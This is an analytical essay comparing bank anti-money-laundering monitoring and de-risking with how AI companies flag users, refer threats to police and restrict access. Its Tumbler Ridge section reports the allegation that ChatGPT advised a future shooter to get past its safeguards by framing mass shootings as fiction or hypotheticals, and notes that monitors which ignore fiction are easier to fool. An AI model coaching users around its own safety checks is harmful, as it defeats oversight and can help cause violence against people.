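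### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, neglect its anti-money-laundering program and file inaccurate currency transaction reports. It agreed to pay almost $1.9 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

The bank's largest failure was in coverage. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the bank admitted that between January 2018 and April 2024 its software did not check 92% of transactions, which made up 74% of the total value, or $18.3 trillion. The software ignored domestic electronic transfers through the clearing system, most checks, and transfers between accounts at the bank. Better rules could not have found laundering in the unchecked transactions. If laundering had been spread evenly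 over all transactions, even perfect rules would have found only 8% of it, though the real limit may have been higher because many of the unchecked payments were low-risk.

Some of the rules that did run were almost useless. In 2020 the bank applied two existing rules to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. They flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped these customers' Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever trigger an alert. In 2021 its AML executives told a regulator that they were monitoring Zelle with these two rules, which was literally true.

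TD Bank could have discovered such gaps by having analysts check whether any activity just below each rule's threshold deserved a report. Many banks do this, and a TD Bank executive described the practice approvingly to colleagues in 2018. Yet between 2018 and 2022 the bank tested only one of its roughly 40 rules this way. It also removed at least nine rules and added none, largely to save money. For transactions with high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives", and a bank can always lower that volume by monitoring less.

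The bank's best-known launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million through it between 2018 and early 2021, mostly by depositing cash into other people's accounts. On one day in July 2020, he made cash transactions of $372,000 at one branch and $290,000 at another. Branch staff noticed, and one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

Head office also received warnings. Reports throughout 2020 flagged accounts linked to Sze's network, including those of two companies that had bought $8.5 million in bank checks, almost all with cash. The executive in charge of the US program said she did not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives also received them. She was the only recipient, so nobody read them carefully. The bank filed CTRs on Sze's deposits, but more than 500 of them did not name him as the person handing over the cash, so a detective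 who searched for his name would not have found them.

Sze told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD Bank was by far the most permissive. This fits Gao and colleagues' argument that lax banks attract criminals, though it is one launderer's account.

The bank also responded slowly when it recognised a problem. Customers moved more than $5 billion through accounts that it had already decided to close. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) attributes the backlogs of unreviewed alerts and of customers whose accounts were due to be closed to understaffing. The order also describes a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money) that moved more than $300 million through the bank from 2018 to 2023. TD Bank filed its first SARs about the scheme only after police asked about it in 2021, and those SARs covered about 1% of the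 suspicious activity.

Regulators had fined TD Bank $37.5 million in 2013 over an earlier Ponzi scheme. In that case the bank's software raised alerts, but employees FinCEN described as poorly trained didn't recognise what the alerts meant, and the bank reported about $900 million in suspicious transactions late. The fine was less than 2% of what the bank earned in 2023. In Takáts's model, a bank won't pay for monitoring if it expects fines to be too low, and TD Bank looks like an example. Heavy fines may lead banks to file too many reports, but FinCEN found that TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

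### Warnings that banks did not act on

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, failed mainly in deciding how to respond to warnings. Its Estonian branch attracted customers from Russia and elsewhere by letting them move large sums with little oversight, and some of the branch's employees helped them hide who owned the money. By February 2014 at the latest, internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower had alerted the bank to highly suspicious transactions by some of these customers. According to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, the bank then lied about its customers and its monitoring to the American banks that processed its dollar payments. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion.

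The branch sent $160 billion through American banks for its foreign customers between 2008 and 2016. This is the total for all these customers, and the plea does not establish how much of it was criminal, although the figure is often taken as the amount laundered.

The American banks could not see Danske's customers directly, so they depended on Danske's answers to their questions. An AI company is in a similar position when another business builds an app on its model. The company sees the requests but has to rely on the business for much of what it knows about the people who sent them.

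In some cases, banks kept moving money for customers they had already reported, according to the FinCEN Files, a series of stories published in September 2020 by BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The stories were based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports (SARs), which described over $2 trillion in transactions. Because the banks had detected and reported the activity, any failure lay in the response.

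Continuing the payments was not necessarily wrong. Filing a SAR doesn't by itself oblige an American bank to close the account, and police sometimes ask a bank to keep one open so they can follow the money. But a bank can also treat the report as protection for itself and keep earning fees. The leaked reports alone can't always show which happened. They were also an unrepresentative selection, about 0.02% of the SARs filed between 2011 and 2017, and the $2 trillion is money that banks found suspicious, not money proven to be criminal.

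### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The first steps of OpenAI's monitoring worked. In June 2025 its software flagged the account, and employees reviewed it. According to one of the lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims' families, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees were involved in the review and that some wanted to call the Canadian police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms that staff considered referring the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not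 contact them.

The two sides disagree about how the company reached that decision. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part. No court has yet tested either account.

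Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold. OpenAI's policy required a risk that was both credible and imminent. A reviewer could have believed that the user was likely to hurt someone one day but found no sign that she would do it soon, and she did not attack for another eight months. If so, the reviewers could have applied the rule correctly, and the fault would lie in a rule that excluded early warnings. Police can do most with an early warning because they have time to talk to the family, check for guns and involve a doctor.

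The ban may also have made the shooter harder to monitor. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed it, so she looked like a new user. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public. A bank that closes an account over suspected crime will usually have filed a SAR that police can search for, whereas OpenAI's ban left no record outside the company.

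Better detection of violent talk might not have been enough either. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A monitor that learns to ignore violent fiction will be easier to fool in this way.

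In the letter to Canada's AI minister quoted earlier, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for referrals and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary also committed the company to direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. The direct contacts should make referrals faster. OpenAI has not published evidence of how often it now recognises banned users who return, and the new referral criteria would not have fixed its earlier failure to do so.

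### The lawsuits and the police investigation

The RCMP is still investigating the shooting. Canada's federal government responded with Bill C-34, and British Columbia with a lawsuit, but most of the legal dispute is in California, where OpenAI is based. Seven families sued there in April 2026, the month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

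OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. It argued that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could explain the causes of the shooting are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The argument is self-interested but includes a reasonable point. To judge whether a referral would have prevented the attack, a court has to know what the police and doctors already knew about the shooter and what they would have done with one more warning.

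Where the case is heard also affects how much OpenAI might have to pay. The plaintiffs argue that some families could recover very little under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. In Takáts's terms, the choice of court helps set the fine for a missed case, and so affects how inclined AI companies will be to report.

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting and had asked the judge to dismiss them all. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the central dispute. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the constitutional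 right to free speech protects conversations with a chatbot.

The comparison with therapists is strongest on confidentiality, since people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. It is weaker on judgment, because a therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions and may have known them for years, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read a chat transcript from someone they have never spoken to.

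On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations be released on 8 December, except those about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation as a reason, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and British Columbia opposed it. The ruling covers only public access to the documents, not whether OpenAI should have called the police.

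### Anthropic's reports to police

Two of Anthropic's police referrals became public in 2026. In the first, a Claude user wrote on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned him and called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

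A spokesperson for Anthropic called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The company did flag, review and report the message. But more than three days passed between the message and the call, which would have been a long time if the man had meant it. The public record doesn't show how much of that time the message spent waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to report this threat because it was against its own staff, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would treat an equally vague threat against strangers.

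In the second case, a 30-year-old woman told Claude early on Saturday 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office in Lee County, Florida, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. Some later accounts place the arrest in October, but Constantin traces it to a local news report from 30 September.

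All five steps worked in the Florida case, in that a serious threat reached the police within days. It is much less certain that Anthropic prevented a shooting. The woman said she used AI as a "diary". She is charged with making a written threat, so prosecutors don't have to prove that she would have carried it out, and a conviction would not show that Anthropic had correctly predicted an attack.

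The two known cases are a poor sample of all referrals. OpenAI alone made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, and journalists have reported the details of very few.

### When the companies say they will call

OpenAI's published rule is to notify police of an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

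Anthropic's wording is broader because it covers damage to property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But Anthropic states only what it may do, while OpenAI states what it will do. A user who reads Anthropic's policy can't tell whether a violent joke would lead to a police visit. Brinsa objects that Anthropic doesn't disclose who decides whether to report a conversation, how quickly they decide, what threshold they use, or what happens to flagged conversations that it doesn't report.

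Publishing a fully detailed threshold would help people evade it, just as knowing the $10,000 threshold for cash reports helps people avoid them by splitting up their deposits. Anthropic could still publish who decides whether to refer a conversation to police, how long a review usually takes and how many flagged conversations it does not refer, without revealing which words trigger a flag.

The table shows which steps worked and which failed in each case.

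| Case | Steps that worked | Steps that failed or remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| TD Bank, 2018–2024 | Detection of Sze, by branch staff and internal reports | Coverage of most payments; review of the internal reports; slow closure of accounts |
| Danske Bank, from 2014 | Detection, by auditors and a whistleblower | Decision: the bank misled its American partners |
| FinCEN Files | Detection, review and the decision to report | Response: some payments continued, with or without good reason |
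| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Coverage and detection; a ban | Decision not to refer; detection of the second account |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | Detection, review and referral | Speed; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Florida, September 2026 | All steps up to the arrest | Whether she would have attacked anyone |

In all six cases, a person or an automated system detected the danger in time to act on it. A rule about who must read a warning and what they must do next would have helped more than better classifiers.

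### Whether the law should require reports

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, wants the law to require AI companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. A referral takes staff time and may anger a company's users, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. If the plaintiffs are right that executives overruled OpenAI's investigators, a legal duty to report would have prevented the executives from making that decision. It would also set the same threshold for every company, so the chance of police learning about a threat would not depend on which chatbot the person used.

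The banking cases weaken this argument a little. TD Bank left most of its payments unmonitored even though it had a legal duty to report, regulators inspected it, and it had already been fined for the same kind of failure. A duty to report works only if someone checks that the company is monitoring for activity it would have to report.

The main argument against a duty to report is that companies would report defensively, for the reasons Takáts gives, and that many of the people they reported would be in distress rather than dangerous. Some people are both. According to Corley's ruling, the Tumbler Ridge shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. Many other troubled teenagers must write to chatbots about rage and revenge, and very few of them will attack anyone. For some of them, armed officers at the door could make a crisis worse. Others might stop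 confiding in chatbots, so they would lose a source of comfort and there would be fewer warnings of attacks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a duty to report raised one company's referrals from 200 a quarter to 20,000, that each referral led to a police visit, and that one visit in 1,000 seriously injured the person visited. The additional visits would seriously injure about 20 people every quarter. That could be worthwhile if the extra referrals prevented several mass shootings, but not if they mostly sent police to people who were venting. Nobody has measured how often such visits cause serious injuries or how many shootings such referrals prevent.

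A narrower duty would avoid much of this harm. The law could require a report only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible threat to real people, and could forbid other departments from overruling that conclusion. Such a law would have required OpenAI to call the RCMP if the plaintiffs' account of June 2025 is accurate, but might not have if OpenAI's is. Companies could respond by pressing reviewers to reach milder conclusions, so inspectors would need to read a sample of the cases reviewers dismissed. Still, a narrow duty seems better than one that covers every suspicion, because it addresses the specific failure alleged at Tumbler Ridge without sending police to everyone a classifier flags.

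### Why these cases can't give an error rate

People know about the shooter's ChatGPT account because of what she did afterwards. Suppose 1,000 accounts flagged in 2025 contained equally alarming conversations, and she was the only one of those users to attack anyone. A threshold low enough to refer her would also have sent police to the other 999 people. If only two accounts were that alarming, police would have disturbed one other person. Readers will be able to judge from the released conversations how alarming hers were, but not how many other users wrote similar things.

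Recall can't be measured from famous failures either. If one company misses two of four planned attacks and another misses two of 40, their recall is 50% and 95%, but each has two disasters in the news. The attacks they prevented get almost no notice, because nothing happened and it is hard to prove that an attack would have taken place.

The banking cases have the same bias. Prosecutors had already caught Sze and other launderers when they examined TD Bank's monitoring. A bank with equally large gaps won't appear in any court record if nobody has caught its criminal customers. So the plea shows that a large bank can leave most of its payments unmonitored for years, but not how many banks do.

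OpenAI could test how many more users a lower threshold would lead it to refer to police. It could disguise the details of the shooter's conversations from June 2025 and mix them with a random sample of others that its software flagged that month. Outside reviewers who didn't know which user became a killer would decide which ones to refer. If they picked hers and only a few others, the original decision would look like a clear mistake. The case for blaming OpenAI's original reviewers would be much weaker if the outside reviewers also picked hundreds of others, or didn't pick hers at all.

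## How monitoring costs lead to the exclusion of whole groups

A bank that worries about a customer can refuse the customer's business without investigating or reporting anything. De-risking means refusing a whole category of customers instead of judging each one's risk, so people can lose their accounts even if no one suspected them of a crime.

### The calculation behind de-risking

A bank that cares only about profit keeps a customer if:

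revenue > cost of monitoring + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Suppose a small money-transfer shop earns a bank $100 a year. Monitoring the shop costs $60, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it launders money and the bank has to pay a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so the bank loses $60 a year on the shop. A bank with 10,000 such shops would drop all of them, although 9,999 are innocent.

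The bank would rather drop only the guilty shop. It makes $40 from each shop after ordinary monitoring, so a further check to identify the launderer is worth running only if it costs less than $40 a shop. If the check costs $50 a shop, closing every account is cheaper. De-risking happens when telling innocent and guilty customers apart costs more than the customers are worth to the bank.

Small customers are therefore the most likely to be dropped. A chain that brought in $1,000 a year in revenue, with the same monitoring cost and risk, would net the bank $840. The bank could keep the small shop by charging it more, but then migrants would pay more to send money home.

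The bank's calculation doesn't include the harm to the customer. If losing an account costs each shop $500, closing all 10,000 accounts saves the bank $600,000 but costs the shops $5 million.

Banks also drop customers for reasons unrelated to AML rules. A customer may bring in too little money to cover ordinary costs, or managers may fear bad publicity. AML rules are the cause only if the bank would have kept the customer without the extra monitoring and the risk of a penalty. Outsiders can rarely check this, because banks don't publish the revenue and costs for each customer.

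### What customers report

In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of money-transfer companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. Companies that had lost accounts had more reason to answer, so the true shares may have been lower.

The Charity and Security Network, which works on behalf of nonprofits, published a survey in 2017 of a random sample of American charities that work abroad. About two-thirds had had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37%, but only 6% had lost an account. Counting only closed accounts would therefore miss most of the trouble. A delay of several weeks can be serious for a charity paying for food or medicine.

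American Muslims also report more difficulty with banks than the general public does. In a 2023 study by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which researches American Muslims, about 27% reported problems. The survey can't show that banks acted because of religion. Muslims may be more likely to send money to countries that banks consider risky, and rules about those countries can burden them even if nobody at the bank considers religion.

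The choice of countries matters for the same reason. Harari, Kafteranis and colleagues (2025), in *Know your red flags*, cite research showing that official lists of risky countries include too many weak states and omit powerful ones with similar problems, such as the United States. They also cite a case in which AI systems systematically excluded ethnic minorities from banking. They propose scoring each country's financial secrecy from 0 to 100, using an index from the Tax Justice Network, where most of them work. A scale would be fairer than a list with a sharp cut-off, but banks would still judge an honest customer by a country's average risk.

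### What banks told GAO

GAO asked banks about their reasons in a 2018 review of the US-Mexico border. It surveyed 406, including all 115 that operated in the border region. The weighted response rate was 46.5%, and most of the estimates below have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Between 2014 and 2016, about 80% of the border banks closed at least one account for reasons related to money laundering risk. This isn't evidence of de-risking, because banks ought to close some accounts, and GAO's definition excludes closures based on credible evidence of a crime. But over 70% closed the accounts of small businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and used car dealers.

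The most common reason the banks gave for refusing or limiting whole types of business was that the business fell outside their risk tolerance (88%). The next was that such customers attracted closer attention from regulators (80%). GAO considered this second reason a possible sign of de-risking. Many banks (69%) also said they couldn't manage the risk, for instance because they lacked staff.

Interviews with 19 of the banks fit the calculation closely. One had stopped serving money-transfer businesses because it earned little from them and wanted to look good to its regulator. Another stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business, because a penalty might have shut down the bank. A third said that many banks had stopped serving cross-border businesses after HSBC's 2012 settlement of more than $1.9 billion.

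GAO's findings also link de-risking to defensive reporting. Border banks most often cited SAR filings as their reason for closing accounts (93%). Three of the 19 banks generally closed an account automatically after a set number of SARs, between one and four. Yet some banks told GAO that they had filed SARs to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. A bank with an automatic rule could therefore close an innocent customer's account because of a report it had filed only to protect itself.

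Closures affected a small share of customers. The 15 banks that gave GAO figures for personal accounts in the border region closed 5,396 of them in 2016, including 4,402 at one very large bank. At the two banks responsible for most closures, less than half a percent of all accounts were closed. But the effects on those customers could be severe. A produce trader told GAO that her bank had closed her account because of the volume of money coming from her affiliated Mexican business. She needed almost seven months to open another. Produce accounted for nearly a quarter of jobs and wages in her town, Nogales, Arizona.

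Whole towns can lose services when banks close branches, but the link between these closures and AML rules is weaker. Calexico, California, lost five of its six branches between 2013 and 2016. In GAO's statistical model, a county with 200 SARs per billion dollars of deposits was about eight percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the next year than a county with none. SAR counts reflect crime as well as compliance work, so the model can't show that the rules caused the closures. The most urban counties were 22 percentage points more likely to lose a branch than the most rural ones, which may reflect the spread of mobile banking. Six of the ten banks that discussed their branch closures said AML compliance played no part.

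De-risking can also make laundering harder to detect. Reg Report's *GAO recaps ‘de-risking’ findings in hearing, again suggests review of BSA/AML rules* (2018) describes testimony that firms sending money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia had lost bank accounts because of the extra monitoring they required. GAO warned that money sent outside banks is harder to trace and more open to laundering and terrorist financing. A bank that closes such an account reduces its own risk, but if a family then sends cash with a traveller, no bank has a record of it and the police may lose useful information.

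GAO recommended that regulators examine how fear of enforcement influences banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had still not done so in April 2020, according to the Charity & Security Network.

### Low profits and other motives

The US Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to exclude customers. It found that the worst affected were small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk places, and foreign banks that make few payments. The law firm Davis Polk objected in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the Treasury had played down the government's role in these exclusions.

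Both explanations can be right. The shop in the example would earn the bank $100 if not for $60 in monitoring and a $100 expected penalty, and the government influences both. The Treasury itself included compliance costs among the factors that determine profitability. If a customer's account would lose money even without AML rules, low profit is a separate cause, and changing the rules wouldn't help.

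The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank regulation in the EU, found that banks had a similar mixture of motives. Its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on ‘de-risking’* (2022) lists compliance costs that exceed profits, risks to a bank's reputation, and a lack of the expertise needed to assess unusual businesses. Affected customers included asylum seekers, charities, payment companies and other banks. The EBA accepts that refusing an individual customer can be right, but says that dropping whole categories can be a sign that a bank manages its risks badly.

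The *Thematic review of the de-risking phenomenon* (2025) by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, surveyed ten banks, which had rejected about 11% of companies' account applications in 2024. Most of these rejections were unrelated to AML law, but AML obligations were the reason for about half of the banks' decisions to end existing relationships with companies. These figures rely on the banks' own explanations, and FIN-FSA criticised the banks' records of rejections and closures. Still, they suggest that blaming AML rules for every refusal would greatly overstate the rules' effect.

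Britain's figures are harder to interpret. Banks there closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and more than 343,000 in 2021–22, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. Some of these accounts belonged to fraudsters, or to people who had let criminals use them. A parliamentary committee reported in 2024 that eight large banks had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total. The banks gave "risk appetite" as the reason for only about 4,000 of these closures. But such labels are vague, and a bank can describe the same unprofitable customer as a commercial problem or as a risk.

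### Effects on trade and lending

Banks also drop other banks. A local bank usually can't send money directly to every foreign bank, so it holds an account with a large international bank, called a correspondent, which makes payments for it. In *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas and colleagues studied what happened to exporters when local banks lost their correspondents.

Many correspondent banks withdrew after June 2014, when US authorities fined BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions. Borchert and colleagues asked 91 local banks in 28 economies why. The most common answer (37%) was that the business didn't justify the cost of extra checks on customers. Another 32% pointed to stricter enforcement of AML and terrorist financing rules, and only 3% to lower demand from their own customers. This is some of the clearest evidence that monitoring costs and penalties cause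 de-risking, although it comes from the banks that lost the service rather than those that ended it.

The researchers then compared exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. In places where a local bank had lost a correspondent, firms became less likely to export than similar firms elsewhere. They made up for only part of their lost exports by selling more at home, and four years later they employed about 12% fewer people than the comparison firms.

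The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. The 2023 paper matched firms with nearby bank branches and found that affected firms were 35 percentage points less likely to export after four years. A later column by Borchert and De Haas, republished by IPP Media as *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), used each firm's main bank and put the figure at about 20 points. By that method, affected firms' export revenue was 57% lower. Smaller and younger firms were affected most.

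Both methods assume that affected and unaffected firms would otherwise have developed similarly. The two groups' exports had followed similar paths beforehand, which supports this assumption. *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues), the final version of the paper, adds in its abstract that the losses were large enough to reduce exports of whole products from the more exposed countries.

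Exporters suffered partly because they had few alternatives. The five largest US banks hold 92% of American banks' trade finance claims, so a bank that loses one correspondent may struggle to find another. Outcomes can be better when other banks take over the business. *Anti-money laundering enforcement, banks, and the real economy* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2020) found that tighter US enforcement was especially costly for small banks, which withdrew from counties prone to laundering. Large banks expanded there, and the number of small businesses, property prices and some local wages rose. But the study (later revised by Ağca and Slutzky as *Weight of Compliance*, 2026) measured whole counties, and a county's economy can grow even if some restaurant owners there still can't open an account.

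AML rules can also harm innocent businesses even when no bank closes their accounts. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) examines a 2008 rule in Colombia that made banks guard against laundering. Deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then lent less in towns with little or no trafficking.

In an earlier version of the paper, Slutzky and colleagues found that small firms whose lenders were one standard deviation more exposed to the rule had a 9.3% larger fall in sales. The rule seems to have kept drug money out of banks, as the government intended, so the larger fall resulted from successful enforcement rather than de-risking. The study doesn't count the benefits of having less drug money in the financial system.

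### Attempts to keep accounts open

Regulators have often responded with guidance. The EBA has told banks since 2016 to judge customers individually and has explained how to manage the risks they pose. The US Treasury recommended better training for examiners so that banks would face consistent expectations. Guidance can reduce a bank's fear of a penalty, but only if the bank trusts examiners to follow it. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to judge AML programs by their effectiveness could also reduce that fear.

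The shop in the example shows why modest reforms may not be enough. If simpler rules cut the bank's cost of monitoring the shop from $60 to $20, the bank would still lose $20 a year. If clearer guidance instead halved the chance of a penalty, the bank would lose $10. With both changes, the bank would make $30 a year and have a reason to keep the shop as a customer.

The EU also gives people who live there legally a right to a basic payment account. FIN-FSA thinks this probably explains why Finnish banks rejected only about 0.8% of individuals' applications in 2024, compared with 11% of companies'. Companies differ from individuals in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the legal right, but the right plausibly makes a large difference because it stops banks from refusing someone for being unprofitable.

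The right applies only as far as the bank can meet its AML obligations, and the EBA complained that the law doesn't explain how the two interact. Asylum seekers may lack the documents a bank usually accepts, and charities and other organisations can't use the right because it belongs to consumers. Payment companies have a separate right to fair access, which EU countries interpret differently. The EBA also reminds banks that they can limit a risky customer to basic services. This restricts what a criminal could do with the account while still letting an honest customer receive wages and pay rent.

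For contracts made since April 2026, payment firms in Britain must generally give customers 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions when they suspect serious crime. The notice gives a business time to find another bank, but doesn't require any bank to accept it.

People in the United States have no general right to a bank account. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against banks refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank dislikes their lawful business. The order required regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in their guidance and examinations, and to look for banks that had discriminated in the past.

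The order most helps customers whom banks refuse for fear of criticism, such as gun dealers. It could also help customers at the border, where 68% of the banks that had closed accounts over laundering risk cited the reputational risk of a type of customer. It helps a Somali money-transfer shop that costs $160 to serve and brings in $100 much less, because the bank can truthfully cite the cost. A Muslim charity may have a case if the bank acted because of the charity's religion, but probably not if the bank objected to the cost of checking payments to Syria.

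Under a second order, Executive Order 14406 on the integrity of the financial system, FinCEN proposed changes to customer checks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Banks would no longer have to identify a company's owners each time the company opened another account, a change FinCEN had already allowed as an exception. The rule would also state explicitly that banks may ask for more information about owners to reduce risk or satisfy supervisors.

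The first change makes established companies with several accounts cheaper to serve, but it doesn't help a new company that can't open its first account. The second could help a foreign owner with good documents prove that a business is honest, or it could lead banks to demand papers that some owners can't provide. FinCEN was still inviting comments in early December, so nobody could yet have measured the effect on any group.

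### How the calculation applies to AI

Automated monitoring costs an AI company little per user, but human review can cost more than a subscription. Suppose a biologist pays $240 a year for a chatbot, and software flags 100 of her conversations. At five minutes per conversation and $60 an hour for a reviewer, checking them all costs $500. To avoid this expense, the company could ignore the flags, close her account, or block risky biology questions for everyone and let some professionals apply for an exception.

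Blocking a topic is milder than de-risking by a bank, because a biologist who can't ask a chatbot about one topic can still use it for other work. The cost of review may also fall as language models do more of it. AI companies don't yet face a settled equivalent of a bank's expected penalty for missed cases, but if courts made them pay for such cases, users who set off many flags would become less attractive customers.

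Many existing restrictions have other causes, however. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in several countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US sanctions restrict much of what American companies can sell to people in Iran and North Korea, so better monitoring alone would not let an AI company serve them. Ordinary users in China are not under such sanctions and are excluded more because of the companies' own security policies. Chinese law also restricts which chatbots the public may use.

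In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional limits to bar any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that governments in those regions could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to help military projects or rival AI developers.

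A design firm in Singapore with a 60% Chinese parent company can't use Claude, even if all its staff and clients are there. A firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder passes the ownership test, although that shareholder may have a lot of influence. The rule concerns ownership and location, so it doesn't exclude a Chinese citizen who lives in London and wants a personal account.

Anthropic's decision to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party differs from the bank's decision about the money-transfer shop, because Anthropic gave up profitable customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the decision had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Security policy therefore explains the decision better than monitoring cost does.

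Anthropic can't easily find out which Chinese-owned firms would pass information to a government, and resellers have already hidden thousands of users from its regional checks. A rule about ownership is much easier to apply than judging companies one by one, but it also excludes many harmless users, as a ban on every state-linked institution would exclude civilian scientists.

### Identity checks and vetted access

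Anthropic checks some users' identities, and OpenAI has required organisations to verify theirs before they can use some models through its programming interface. Checks of this kind usually involve a government identity document and often a photograph of the person's face.

Most adults in rich countries can pass such a check. But the World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that the checking software may not accept. Refugees may have left their documents behind. A dissident with a valid passport may be afraid to link it to private conversations. Undercover tests showed that banks apply their own identity checks unevenly, so we can learn little from a formal rule about who gets through.

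Identity checks can also widen access. A company that can't recognise a banned user who returns may restrict everyone who looks similar. If it can confirm that a developer in Lagos is a real person with one account, it has less reason to distrust all new accounts from Nigeria. Whether checks widen access overall depends on how many honest users fail them and whether those users can prove who they are another way.

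For cybersecurity and biology, proof of identity may not be enough, because the companies also want to know what the user does. Both therefore vet users who apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI's cyber program, which began in February 2026, lets both individuals and organisations verify themselves. A hospital's security team or a university laboratory can point to an employer, a website and a record of past work.

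A student teaching herself to find security flaws has none of these, and neither does a biologist between jobs. Feldman and colleagues' proposal for protein-design tools would exclude them too. Applicants from poorer countries may work for institutions a reviewer in San Francisco has never heard of. If reviewers approve only familiar names, vetted access will mainly serve large organisations in rich countries.

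There are still good reasons for vetting. A reviewer often can't tell an attacker from a defender by reading a request, and mistakenly helping an attacker build a biological weapon could kill many people. In the earlier rule for acting on a flag, the harm prevented (M) is then so large that a company can justify refusing the most dangerous help to many innocent applicants. The argument is much weaker for routine security questions, where refusals prevent less harm and affect more people.

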